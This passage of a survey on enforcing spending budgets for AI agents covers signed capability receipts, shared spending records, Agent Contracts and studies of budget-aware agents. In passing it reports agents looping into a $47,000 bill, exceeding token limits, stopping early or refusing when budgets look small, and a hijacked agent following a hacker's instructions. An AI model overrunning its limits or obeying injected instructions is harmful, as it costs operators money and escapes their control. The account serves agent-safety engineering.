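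The type protects against a developer forgetting the lock. A Python program without the lock still runs and may overspend, whereas trying to share a Budget between two sub-agents causes an error before the program has spent anything. This matters most in large programs that many people change, where one person may write the lock and another may later add a sub-agent that ignores it.

It is less clear how much this would help in practice. Delegation accounts for only 11 of the 110 reports. Khan says the type most directly addresses another 12, in which the framework had no working budget, but an ordinary counter could also fix those. Roughly 70 to 80 percent of the confirmed incidents involve Python frameworks, which can't use Rust's compiler checks unless someone rewrites them. Khan's Python version marks each budget as used while the program is running, so it can catch a mistake only when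 the faulty code runs. Nobody has measured whether developers who adopt the library have fewer overruns.

Khan recommends relying on the provider's own cap when an agent uses only one provider, because a bug in the customer's program can't bypass it. For customers who need a separate limit for each agent, or one limit across several providers, Khan suggests adding a budget inside the program. Using both makes sense because some provider caps take effect late. A reservation against the program's budget stops the agent before it overspends, and if the agent gets around that, the provider's cap still stops it eventually.

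Both the lock and the Rust type work only inside one running program. If a company runs copies of an agent on ten machines and starts each with a $10 budget, the agents can spend $100 without any of them exceeding its budget. To keep the total to $10, the machines need a shared record of spending or a way to pass parts of one budget between them.

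## Bounded capability receipts: a budget joined to a list of permitted actions

A bounded capability receipt is a signed file that states what an AI agent may do, how much it may spend and when its permission ends. A shared database counts the spending, so several machines can draw on one budget without exceeding it. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes the file format and the rules for the database.

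The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. The IETF has not endorsed it. Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol, Inc., its only author, describes it as experimental. The September 2026 version is the seventh since Schrock posted the first on 19 July, so the details may well change again.

### Why a signature can't hold a budget

Schrock's central claim is that a signed budget without a shared record of spending is only "replayable budget metadata". The signature shows that nobody has altered the amount, but the file stays the same after every purchase, so it can't show how much is left.

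A database without the signed file can count spending, but the agent has no proof of its terms to show another service. Schrock therefore treats the file and the database as two parts of one design. Similarly, in *AGENTCAP* (2026), another proposal for controlling agents, a signed token states how many calls the agent starts with, and a gateway checks how many remain.

A bounded capability receipt is therefore a form of account-based prepaid value, even though the agent carries a file showing the starting balance. The current balance is kept in the database.

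### The sample receipt

Schrock's example gives a purchasing agent $2,500 to spend within 24 hours. Several fields contain a digest, a short value computed from some data. Altering the data changes the digest.

| Field | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | An operator's web address | Tells the service whose signature to check |
| Subject | procurement-7 | Names the agent |
| Authorization | Digest of an earlier approval | Identifies the decision to create this receipt |
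| Scope | A list with one action identifier | Limits what the agent may do |
| Budget | 250000, US dollars, scale 2 | Sets the total at $2,500 |
| Holder | Digest of a secret | Lets the agent prove that the receipt is its own |
| Threshold | 2 of 3 | Sets how many pieces of the secret the holder needs |
| Revocation mode | Cascade | Makes a cancellation reach sub-agents too |
| Parent | None | Shows that no other receipt funded this one |
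| Validity | 8 p.m. on 18 July to 8 p.m. on 19 July 2026 | Sets the 24 hours |
| Signature | The issuer's | Reveals any change to the other fields |

The scale gives the number of decimal places, so 250000 means $2,500.00. A program that ignored it would read the budget as $250,000.

The receipt also contains the public key that matches its signature, but a service must check the signature with a key it already trusts. Otherwise, the service would accept a million-dollar receipt from anyone who signed one and enclosed the matching key.

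The holder's secret works like a PIN, except that the agent sends it with each request. Whoever learns it can spend the rest of the budget on the permitted actions. Schrock offers a safer alternative in which the agent keeps a private key and signs each request.

Schrock's *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (2026) defines how to turn a structured description of an action into a digest. The basic kind of scope is a list of these digests, and an action is in scope only if its digest is on the list. If the description of a purchase includes the supplier, the goods and the price, a receipt that permits 20 boxes of paper for $240 doesn't permit the same paper for $241. An operator who wants to permit "office supplies under $300" has to write a set of comparison rules for such purchases, which Schrock calls a profile.

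A strict list of permitted actions still doesn't limit how often an agent repeats one. An agent with permission to buy that paper could keep ordering it, because Schrock's database rejects a repeated order number but not a repeated action. The budget stops the agent after ten orders, at $2,400.

### A $600 printer, from reservation to reply

Before the agent spends anything, the issuer registers the receipt in the database, which Schrock calls the capability store. The store calculates what is left as

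remaining = total − consumed − reserved.

Suppose the agent has spent $900, has a $300 order in preparation and now requests a $600 printer. The remaining budget is $2,500 − $900 − $300 = $1,300.

1. **Check the scope.** The service that places orders works out for itself what the agent is asking for, without relying on the agent's description, and compares this with the permitted actions.
2. **Reserve.** The store checks that the receipt is valid, that the order number is new and that $600 is no more than $1,300. It then adds $600 to the reserved amount. It does all this in one indivisible step, so two orders can't both claim the same money. The service gets a secret code that proves the reservation is its own, and a deadline for sending the order.
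3. **Admit.** Just before the order goes out, the store checks the deadline and whether anyone has cancelled the receipt. It then moves the $600 from reserved to consumed.
4. **Send.** The service sends the order to the shop.
5. **Close.** The shop confirms the sale, and the store marks the order as executed. It doesn't deduct the money again.

| | Consumed | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
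| Before the order | $900 | $300 | $1,300 |
| After reserving | $900 | $900 | $700 |
| After admitting | $1,500 | $300 | $700 |
| After the shop confirms | $1,500 | $300 | $700 |

The third step doesn't change the remaining budget. It records the last moment at which the store's data guarantees that the shop hasn't received the order.

If the service crashes before that moment, a recovery program can reconcile the order later. After the deadline, the store won't admit the order, so the program can safely return the $600. The store keeps the order number so that nobody can reuse it.

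After admission, Schrock allows the $600 to be returned only if the order never went out, so even a clear reply that the printer is out of stock wouldn't release it. The draft also has no way to return part of a reservation when something costs less than expected. That is tolerable for printers with a listed price, but it would waste much of the budget on requests to language models, because programs often have to reserve several times the true cost.

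### When the reply never arrives

Suppose the connection fails just after the service sends the order. The shop may never have received it, or the shop may have shipped the printer and its reply was lost. The service receives no reply in either case, so it cannot distinguish between them.

If the store returned the $600, the agent could order a printer from another shop. If the first order had gone through after all, the agent would have spent $1,200 while the store recorded $600. Schrock therefore requires the store to record the outcome as indeterminate and keep the $600 charged.

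*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example with two workers that may make one payment each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends one too, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes A has failed and gives its allowance to B. B spends that allowance, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments with permission for two, although each allocation seemed correct when the controller made it.

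Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because a reply can always arrive just after the wait ends. Zhu and Wang prove that a timeout alone can never justify a refund. Their system returns the money only if there is signed proof that the receiving service never accepted the request, and the service has also blocked it from being accepted later. This allows more refunds than Schrock's rule, but it requires a service that can issue such proofs.

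Zhu and Wang tested their rules on a small system with two programs and no real payments. They ran ten scenarios, killed a program mid-task nine times, and found no overspending. When they changed the rules to allow refunds after a timeout, their checker caught the resulting overspending.

The drawback is that an agent can use up its budget without buying anything. After four $600 orders with lost replies, the agent has $100 left and may have no printers. A faulty or malicious agent could drain its budget this way. The issuer can investigate the orders and issue a new receipt, but that raises the total the agent could spend. Schrock accepts the loss of availability as safer than letting the agent spend the same money twice. Mondex made the same choice when it took £5 off the customer's card before adding it to the shop's.

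AP2, Google's protocol for payments by AI agents, has a comparable rule. According to *ActWithin* (2026), once an agent has signed a permission to pay, the protocol limits its ability to sign an overlapping one until it receives an error receipt for the first.

### One receipt and three separate records

All of this assumes that every service uses the same store. That assumption fails if an office supplier, a cloud company and a travel agency all accept the sample receipt but keep separate records.

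The agent spends $2,500 with the supplier, whose record now shows nothing left. The cloud company checks the same receipt. The signature is genuine, the 24 hours haven't ended, and its own record shows no spending, so it accepts another $2,500. The travel agency does the same. The issuer meant to risk $2,500, but its exposure is 3 × $2,500 = $7,500. (The example assumes that each company's purchases are in scope.)

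Nobody has forged anything, and each company's record is correct. A shorter expiry wouldn't help much, since an agent can place three orders in a minute.

Comparing the records at the end of the day would be too late to prevent overspending, as with GeldKarte, and a careless comparison could even hide it. Zhu and Wang describe two copies of a record that each show one unit left. Each copy approves a purchase and changes its figure to zero. If the system then combines the copies by keeping the latest figure, the result is zero, the same as after a single purchase.

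Schrock gives operators three honest options. They can connect every service to one store, name a single service that may accept the receipt, or describe the $2,500 as a limit per service. Competing companies may not want to share a database, so it is more likely that the agent's operator runs the store and a gateway that places all the orders.

An operator could also split the budget into separate receipts, each valid at one company. Total spending would then stay within the budget even if the companies never communicate. However, as with Khan's sub-agents, one share may be too small for a purchase that the whole budget could cover.

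Zhu and Wang prove that no design avoids this trade-off. Suppose two services share a last $100 and have lost contact with each other. If each must be able to approve a $100 purchase without asking the other, both will approve one when both receive a request, because neither can tell that the other has been asked. To prevent overspending, the system has to assign the $100 to one of them in advance or make a service wait.

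A list of used numbers is enough to enforce permissions that the holder may use only once. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes such a list for AP2, similar to the one used in Anonymous Credit Tokens. A budget for many purchases also needs a running total.

Even a correct design has to be set up properly. Schrock's software checks that two services use the same store by comparing a configured label, but it can't prove that they connect to the same physical database.

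### Giving a sub-agent part of the budget

A parent agent funds a sub-agent from its own budget, as if making a purchase. The store reserves the amount from the parent's budget, marks it as consumed, and then registers a new receipt for the sub-agent. If a parent with $2,500 unspent gives a sub-agent $1,000, it has $1,500 left. It can give a second sub-agent $1,000, but the store rejects a third transfer of that size because only $500 remains.

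The delegation rule in *AGENTCAP* only requires a sub-agent's budget to be no larger than its parent's, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) has a similar rule. By itself, such a rule would let an agent with $2,500 create three sub-agents with $2,500 each, so the four agents could spend $10,000 in total. Preventing this requires a running total shared by all four. The remaining budget that AGENTCAP's gateway checks would work if it covers the parent and all its sub-agents.

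Each transfer in Schrock's design names the exact receipt it pays for, so an agent can't use one $1,000 deduction to fund two sub-agents. If the store deducts the money and then fails to register the new receipt, the parent doesn't get an automatic refund. Khan's Rust budgets let a sub-agent return unspent money, but Schrock's draft doesn't describe a way to do this.

The new receipt can be narrower than its parent but not wider. It can't last longer, use another currency or permit more actions. Schrock also requires a check of the whole chain back to the original receipt. Otherwise an agent could leave out a restrictive link or arrange receipts in a circle so that each appears to have a parent.

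### Cancelling a receipt that has children

Schrock's revocation mode determines what happens to sub-agents when their parent's receipt is canceled. Suppose the operator discovers that the main agent is following a hacker's instructions and cancels its receipt. In direct mode, the main agent can't start new orders, but a sub-agent that already has $1,000 can continue until its own receipt expires. In cascade mode, the sub-agent has to stop too.

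Cascade seems the safer choice here, because the hacker may have created the sub-agent. Direct mode is more useful when an operator wants to replace a coordinating agent without interrupting its workers. The issuer sets the mode when signing the receipt, and the agent can't change it later.

A cancellation blocks any reserved order that the service hasn't sent yet, but it can't recall one already sent. An optional emergency freeze does the same for a whole group of receipts at once. Reservations made before the freeze stay invalid after it is lifted.

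In cascade mode, the store must check every ancestor before each order and refuse the order if it can't complete the check. Thousands of sub-agents under one parent could slow the store down, so Schrock tells operators to limit chain length. Still, this is far more control than the bank had over a lost Mondex card.

### Is "research" narrower than "marketing"?

Checking that a sub-agent's budget is no larger than its parent's takes one comparison, because one of any two amounts in the same currency is larger, or they are equal. The limit also holds along a chain of sub-agents. If a child's budget is no larger than its parent's, and a grandchild's is no larger than the child's, then the grandchild's is no larger than the parent's.

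Scopes don't always have these properties. When scopes are lists of exact actions, a child's list is acceptable if every action on it is also on the parent's. A parent that may buy paper and toner can create a child that may buy only paper, but not one that may buy paper and printers.

Labels are harder to compare. Schrock gives the example of a profile that defines which actions count as "research" and which count as "marketing", but doesn't specify whether either label is narrower than the other. If an agent with the research label tries to create a sub-agent with the marketing label, the software must report that it can't decide, rather than guess from the words, and the store must refuse the request. Either activity could be the riskier one, because marketing reaches the public and research can involve confidential data.

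Schrock separates this case, where the profile has no rule for ranking the two labels, from one where the software doesn't have the right profile. In the second case, somebody can supply the profile and run the comparison again. Fetching another copy of the profile doesn't help when the rule itself is missing.

A chain of delegations can also exceed the original permission even when each step passes its own comparison. Suppose a profile lets an agent delegate to any neighbouring category of goods. An agent for office supplies could create one for office furniture, which could create one for home furniture. Each step follows the rule, but a permission to buy paper has led to a permission to buy a sofa. Schrock therefore refuses the grandchild unless the profile's rule is certain to hold along the whole chain. The subset rule for lists of exact actions meets this condition, because a subset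 of a subset is still a subset of the original list.

Refusing is cautious, but it leaves whoever writes the profile with the difficult work of deciding which scopes are narrower than others. If that person carelessly declares marketing narrower than research, the software will apply that rule. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) also leaves this comparison to each field of use. Unlike money, scopes have no common unit, so nobody can add up the permissions of ten agents.

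### What macaroons could already do

Credentials whose permissions the holder can narrow are older than AI agents. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) describe one they designed for sharing files and other services online.

A storage service creates a macaroon from a random number and a checksum, which it computes with a secret key. To let a friend read a file but not change it, the holder adds the restriction "read only" and computes a new checksum from this text, using the old checksum as the key. The holder gives the friend only the new checksum. The friend can add more restrictions in the same way but can't remove "read only", because that would require the old checksum, which the friend never received. To check a macaroon, the service repeats the calculations, starting from its secret key, and sees whether it gets the same checksum.

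Anyone holding a macaroon can add a restriction without contacting the service that created it. In a test by Birgisson and colleagues, adding one took about 55 microseconds. But only the service that created the macaroon can check it, because checking requires a secret key, and anyone with that key could also rewrite the restrictions. Schrock's receipts use public-key signatures, which other services can check.

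*CAPMAS* (2026) adapts macaroons for groups of AI agents, and *AIP* (2026) notes that a delegation proposal from Google DeepMind builds on them. *AIP* also argues that macaroon restrictions are too simple to express a budget. But Birgisson and colleagues let each service decide what restrictions it understands, so a service could easily accept "spend at most $50". The larger difficulty seems to be that, without a shared count, that limit would apply to each macaroon separately.

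Zhu and Wang point out that narrowing a permission doesn't use it up. Ten agents can all have permission to read the same file, but they can't each spend the same $50. A macaroon's holder can therefore narrow its scope offline, whereas Schrock's agents have to contact the store to divide a budget.

### What the signature doesn't promise

Schrock states several limits of the design. It doesn't prevent double spending offline or between separate stores. A valid receipt doesn't show that an action is safe or lawful, and a permitted action that uses little of the budget can still do great damage. The store can't count an order the agent pays for another way, such as with a company credit card.

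The signature also doesn't show that a person approved each purchase. Somebody authorised the creation of the sample receipt, and the agent may then make ten purchases or a hundred without asking again. The threshold of 2 out of 3 means that the holder needs two of the three pieces of the secret. It doesn't require two people to agree, because one person or program could have all three pieces.

A service can require separate approval for more serious actions. Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026) describes a receipt that a named person signs for one specific action before it happens. *Bounded Agents* includes a similar single-use approval, which becomes invalid if the agent changes the target or any other detail. Having to approve every purchase would remove most of the convenience of a $2,500 allowance, so an operator might require approval only above a certain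 price.

Much of the design exists only on paper. Schrock has published a prototype with a working store. Schrock's own team ran all the tests, which include simultaneous orders and the overspending that two separate stores allow. The prototype uses an older receipt format without explicit scope rules, and it doesn't yet recheck for cancellation just before an order goes out. The software doesn't include the rules for reporting comparisons such as research and marketing. Nobody else has built a version, and no business has used the receipts for real transactions. So there is some evidence that the store counts money correctly, but none yet that services could agree on what the receipts permit.

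## Agent Contracts: separate budgets for model tokens, calls, time and money

An agent may stay within a dollar budget and still flood a shared database with requests or keep a customer waiting for hours. Agent Contracts, a framework from January 2026, sets a separate limit for each resource and stops the agent when it reaches any of them.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a team that ran four research agents in late 2025. Two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until the team received a $47,000 bill. A limit on money, time or the number of rounds would have ended the exchange much sooner.

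### The parts of a contract

Ye and Tan write a contract as

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ).

The table explains each part, using an agent that reviews changes to a program.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | What the agent receives | The program and the number of the proposed change |
| *O* | The form and minimum quality of the result | A summary, a list of problems and a decision, with 80% of problems correctly identified |
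| *S* | The tools and skills the agent may use | Running tests, but not making payments |
| *R* | Resource limits | 100,000 model tokens, 50 calls to other services and $5 |
| *T* | Start and duration | 10 minutes from the start |
| Φ | Conditions for success, each with a weight | The review covers every file |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract | A resource runs out, time runs out, somebody cancels, or a serious error occurs |

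The set *S* is the agent's scope. For the resources, let *bᵢ* be the limit on resource *i* and *cᵢ* the amount used so far. The agent must keep

*cᵢ* ≤ *bᵢ* for every *i*.

The agent succeeds if the weights of the conditions it meets add up to at least a threshold θ. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.7, meeting the first two conditions is enough, but meeting the last two isn't.

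A contract starts as a draft. Activating it reserves the resources and starts a monitor, a program outside the agent that counts what the agent uses. The contract then ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated (a resource ran out first), expired (time ran out first) or terminated (somebody cancelled it). An agent that has used exactly 50 of its 50 calls is within its limit but also meets the test for a violation, so the rules conflict in that case.

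The monitor checks after each action and stops the agent if necessary. As with other methods that check afterwards, a single request can exceed the budget, so Ye and Tan suggest limiting the length of each answer.

### Out of calls with $4 left

Suppose two agents have the same four limits. One compares prices at many online shops, and the other waits for a slow database.

| Resource | Limit | Agent comparing prices | Agent waiting for the database |
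|---|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | 100,000 | 40,000 (40%) | 15,000 (15%) |
| Calls | 50 | 50 (100%) | 8 (16%) |
| Time | 600 seconds | 360 seconds (60%) | 600 seconds (100%) |
| Money | $5.00 | $0.90 (18%) | $0.30 (6%) |

Both agents have to stop, although each has more than $4 left. Ye and Tan measure how close an agent is to stopping by the highest percentage it has used of any budget, which is 100% for both. The average for the agent comparing prices would be about 55%, even though it has used up a budget.

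The money limit protects whoever pays, the call limit protects the services the agent uses, and the time limit protects whoever is waiting. Because unspent money can't buy more calls, the operator has to predict how much of each resource the job will need. If the operator sets one limit too low, the agent can be forced to stop even though it has plenty of the other resources left.

### Dividing a contract among sub-agents

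When several agents share a contract, Ye and Tan require conservation. Let *B*⁽ʳ⁾ be the total budget for resource *r*, and *cⱼ*⁽ʳ⁾ the amount agent *j* uses. Then

Σⱼ *cⱼ*⁽ʳ⁾ ≤ *B*⁽ʳ⁾ for every resource *r*.

The budgets a parent agent gives its sub-agents may not add up to more than its own budget for any resource. Suppose a parent has 100,000 model tokens and 50 calls. It wants to give a researcher 50,000 model tokens and 35 calls, and a writer 40,000 model tokens and 20 calls. The model tokens add up to 90,000, which is within budget, but the calls add up to 55, so the parent can't issue both contracts.

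Because the parent also uses resources, the rule in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) counts the parent's use together with its children's budgets, and a program checks the whole plan before any agent calls a model. Khan's Rust type prevents a similar mistake for a single budget.

Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15% of the total as a reserve and adding whatever finished agents leave unspent. If the reserve is 10,000 model tokens and the researcher finishes after using 35,000 of its 50,000, the others can draw on 25,000. Adding the researcher's unspent 15,000 is safe only if it has finished, because a refund after a timeout can lead to the overspending that Zhu and Wang describe. They also note that several agents may hand their work to one shared task, so the software has to track which parent each part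 of the budget came from.

### What the experiments changed

In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. Ye and Tan gave the agents 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on model tokens | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds | 6 | 3 |
| Agents could see their budget | No | Yes |
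| Average model tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 42 (60.0%) | 37 (52.9%) |

The contract cut model token use by 90% and made it much more predictable, with a variance 525 times lower. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 model tokens, more than twice the average, so a few very long runs must have accounted for much of the total.

The limit of 50,000 model tokens probably contributed little to this, since the average run with a contract used only 7% of it. Halving the number of rounds and telling the agents about their budget seem more likely causes, but the experiment changed all three at once. The agents with contracts also solved five fewer problems. That difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

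In another experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. Ye and Tan found no conservation violations, meaning that the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total of 100,000 model tokens. But one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the other two had budgets of 30,000 each and used them up, the three would have used 116,000. Correct allocations therefore don't guarantee that token use stays within the total.

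Two smaller experiments tested other limits. On 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts with quality thresholds and a limit on rounds cut model token use by 23%. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. On 50 logic puzzles, agents solved 70% with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning.

### One total needs exchange rates

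Operators may prefer a single number to a list. If *pᵢ* is the price of one unit of resource *i* and *M* is the total budget, the limits become

Σᵢ *pᵢ* × *cᵢ* ≤ *M*.

The agent comparing prices could then exchange its unspent $4 for more calls. Everything depends on the prices.

Anthropic offers a combined limit for agents it hosts. The customer sets a dollar cap for one session, which pauses at the cap, keeps its files and conversation, and continues if the customer raises the cap. According to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic Adds Dollar Caps to Claude Agent Sessions*, model tokens are charged at list prices, web searches at $10 per thousand, and running time at $0.08 per hour. Five dollars would pay for 500 searches or 62.5 hours of running time. The cap limits spending well but barely limits time, since an agent that hangs for eight hours overnight adds only 64 cents.

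To compare the costs of research agents, *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts each search or page visit as $0.001, a tenth of Anthropic's price for a search. At that rate, $5 buys 5,000 searches.

How much a search helps also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues found that, on the same difficult web research questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash made about 30 searches per question and answered 10.0% correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 and answered 12.6% correctly.

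The price of saving time varies with the task. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a fast mode in which Claude Fable 5.2 writes up to 2.5 times as fast, at $16 per million model tokens read and $80 per million written. A job that reads 1 million model tokens and writes 10,000 costs $16.80 in this mode. One that reads 100,000 and writes 100,000 costs $9.60 but saves about ten times as much time, so no single price per minute fits both jobs. Rates also go out of date as models get cheaper.

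A compromise is to combine only resources with a reasonable exchange rate between them. The experiment in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) weights each kind of model token differently and counts them all against one budget. Time has its own budget, and the run stops when either budget runs out.

### Damage is missing from the list

Agent Contracts counts a call that reads a customer's record the same as one that deletes it. The scope can forbid deletion altogether, but if the job requires some deletions, none of the resource limits in Ye and Tan's list measures how much the agent deletes.

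*Bounded Agents* proposes a budget with six ceilings. One limits compute cost, and the others limit the length of the delegation chain, the total reach of any damage, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, and the combination of actions across separate domains. These other five are closer to what an operator fears, but they are harder to measure than model tokens, which a provider can count. Before the agent acts, somebody has to judge how much damage the action could do.

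### Predicting the cost of a job

An agent that knows its limits could in principle plan its work to fit. To do this, it must be able to estimate how much the rest of a job will cost. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested five frontier models on a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repairs and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. The test had four steps:

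1. An agent attempted a task without a budget limit, while the researchers recorded every turn and its cost.
2. They showed the same model part of the record and the amount spent so far.
3. The model gave a range for the remaining cost or declared the task impossible.
4. They compared its answer with what had actually happened.

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They use this figure for different measures of awareness in different places, so it supports only the general point that better agents aren't reliably better at estimating costs. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at 75.8% of the web research tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 71.1%, but Opus's estimated ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet's.

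All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Even these poor estimates could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if a program stopped each run the first time the model classified the task as impossible.

| Model | Model tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms in checks on successful runs |
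|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The overall success rate would fall by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings come from recorded runs, and asking a model for an estimate after every turn would use model tokens too. For money in the warehouse, simply assuming that the agent would keep spending at its average rate so far was often as accurate as asking the model.

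### Showing an agent its balance

A shopper with $2 left on a card may also plan purchases differently, but the card's issuer only needs the terminal to refuse any sale the balance can't cover. An agent's operator wants to limit spending and get the job done, so how the agent reacts to its balance matters.

Liu and colleagues built a Budget Tracker, which shows an agent after each tool call how many calls it has used and how many remain. It also includes guidance at the start on how to behave when the budget is large or small. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the web research questions.

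| Limit per tool | Tracker | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls, the agent did about as well as it had with no tracker and a limit of 100, and it cost 31% less. But when the limit was 10 in both cases, the agent spent more with the tracker than without it, apparently because seeing that it had calls left encouraged it to use them. On 500 software repairs with a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 36.8% to 55.4%, with almost the same number of calls.

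Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in a more carefully controlled experiment, *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* They asked two open models to make small programming repairs. Some agents had an enforced limit and a sentence stating it, while others had the same limit and an unrelated sentence of similar length, a placebo in case adding any text changed the results.

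In the main test, agents without an enforced limit fixed 73.5% of the programs. A limit the agents didn't know about reduced this to 53.5%, but also cut the model tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179. Agents that knew their limit fixed 57.9%, but agents that saw the unrelated sentence fixed 60.7%, so the increase from 53.5% is not evidence that knowing the limit helped.

Liu and colleagues did not test such a placebo, so part of their gain may come from adding any text at all. But their 18.6-point gain on software repairs is much larger than the 7.2 points Nabi and colleagues got from the unrelated sentence. The tasks also differed, and a limit of 50 calls leaves room to plan, whereas the main limit in Nabi and colleagues' test allowed only about two attempts.

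A visible balance can also lead an agent to do less work. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of model tokens that Claude can see during a job. If the budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the job, do only part of it or stop early. Claude may also exceed the budget to finish an action, because the countdown is "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Anthropic recommends combining the countdown with the enforced limit on output. That limit applies to each request separately, so ten requests limited to 128,000 model tokens each could still produce 1.28 million.

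The countdown counts text only once, even if the agent's software sends it again, so it doesn't track the running bill either. In Anthropic's example, the countdown falls by 19,000 model tokens, while the software sends about 20,800 and the model writes another 15,000.

### Six problems on one balance

An agent with several jobs must also decide how to divide its budget among them. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for the whole set. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model had used without a limit. They also ran each problem separately with different budgets to calculate which division of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers.

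The main results cover 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and tool access. The calculated division did better than the model in 71 of them and equally well in the other. For example, with tools and the tighter budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.60 of six programming problems, compared with 4.90 for the calculated division.

This comparison is demanding, because the calculation uses results that the model couldn't have known in advance. Splitting the budget equally requires no such knowledge and ignores the differences between problems, yet it beat three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers) when they had the looser budget and no tools. Without tools, accuracy was also lower on the last problem than on the first, even though Wang and colleagues had randomised the order.

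With tools and a tight budget, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had used too much of the budget on others. With the looser budget, they more often gave up on a problem after making some progress. Requiring a model to try every problem before taking a second action on any of them helped in some cases. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average on programming from 2.60 to 4.10 but reduced another model's average on abstract reasoning from 1.22 to 0.48.

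*AllocBench* (2026) found that frontier models could divide a budget in the abstract but failed when they had to decide whether building a reusable tool was worth the budget it would initially use. Skill at the abstract task may therefore not carry over to real work.

### Training agents to keep to a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models to work within a budget. The models saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before this training, the larger model completed 37% of its tasks within 36 steps in a simulated world of everyday apps, and the smaller one completed 19%.

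The study compared eleven ways of rewarding the agents. One simple method gave a reward of 1 for finishing the task within budget and 0 for everything else. Another gave −1 whenever an agent went over budget. This generally produced the best compliance, but agents finished fewer tasks, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit. Letting agents run past the budget during training and withholding the reward also taught them more than cutting them off.

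When the budget counted steps, the trained agents adapted by making more calls to other services in each step. They made up to 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with about 1.5 with 32. Agents trained only to finish their tasks made about one call per step whatever their budget. The instructions had advised all the agents to combine calls, so the trained agents didn't invent this tactic. Still, a limit on steps restrains a trained agent's calls less than an operator might expect. Each trained agent also handled only one kind of budget, so the study doesn't show whether one could manage a contract with several budgets.

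None of the agents kept to its budget every time, so Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff outside the agent.

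## AISI's compute measurements: what a fixed number of model tokens buys

An enforced budget limits how many model tokens an agent can use, but it takes testing to find out what the agent can accomplish with them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured this in several studies in 2026. Small budgets stopped agents from finishing long tasks, but newer models got further on the same budget. The price of a given level of performance is also falling, so an unused balance in dollars can buy more performance over time.

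### How AISI varied the budget

Most tests of AI agents have a cap on model tokens, steps or time, mainly to keep the test affordable. An agent that reaches the cap fails the task, and its score looks the same as if it could never have solved it. AISI therefore set much larger caps and recorded how many model tokens each agent had used when it first succeeded. One long run then gives a result for every smaller budget too. If an agent solves a task after 12 million model tokens, it would have failed with a cap of 10 million and succeeded with 20 million. (This assumes that the smaller cap wouldn't have changed how the agent worked.)

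*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study. It used up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks, with caps between 5 million and 100 million model tokens. The main experiment compared three generations of Anthropic's models with three of OpenAI's, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of those attempts, it was told after each answer whether it was correct. When a conversation passed 130,000 model tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary so the agent could continue.

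These counts cover everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning and the conversation it rereads at every step, so the totals cost less than their size suggests. In AISI's March tests, which had a cap of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10.

### Tasks a small budget puts out of reach

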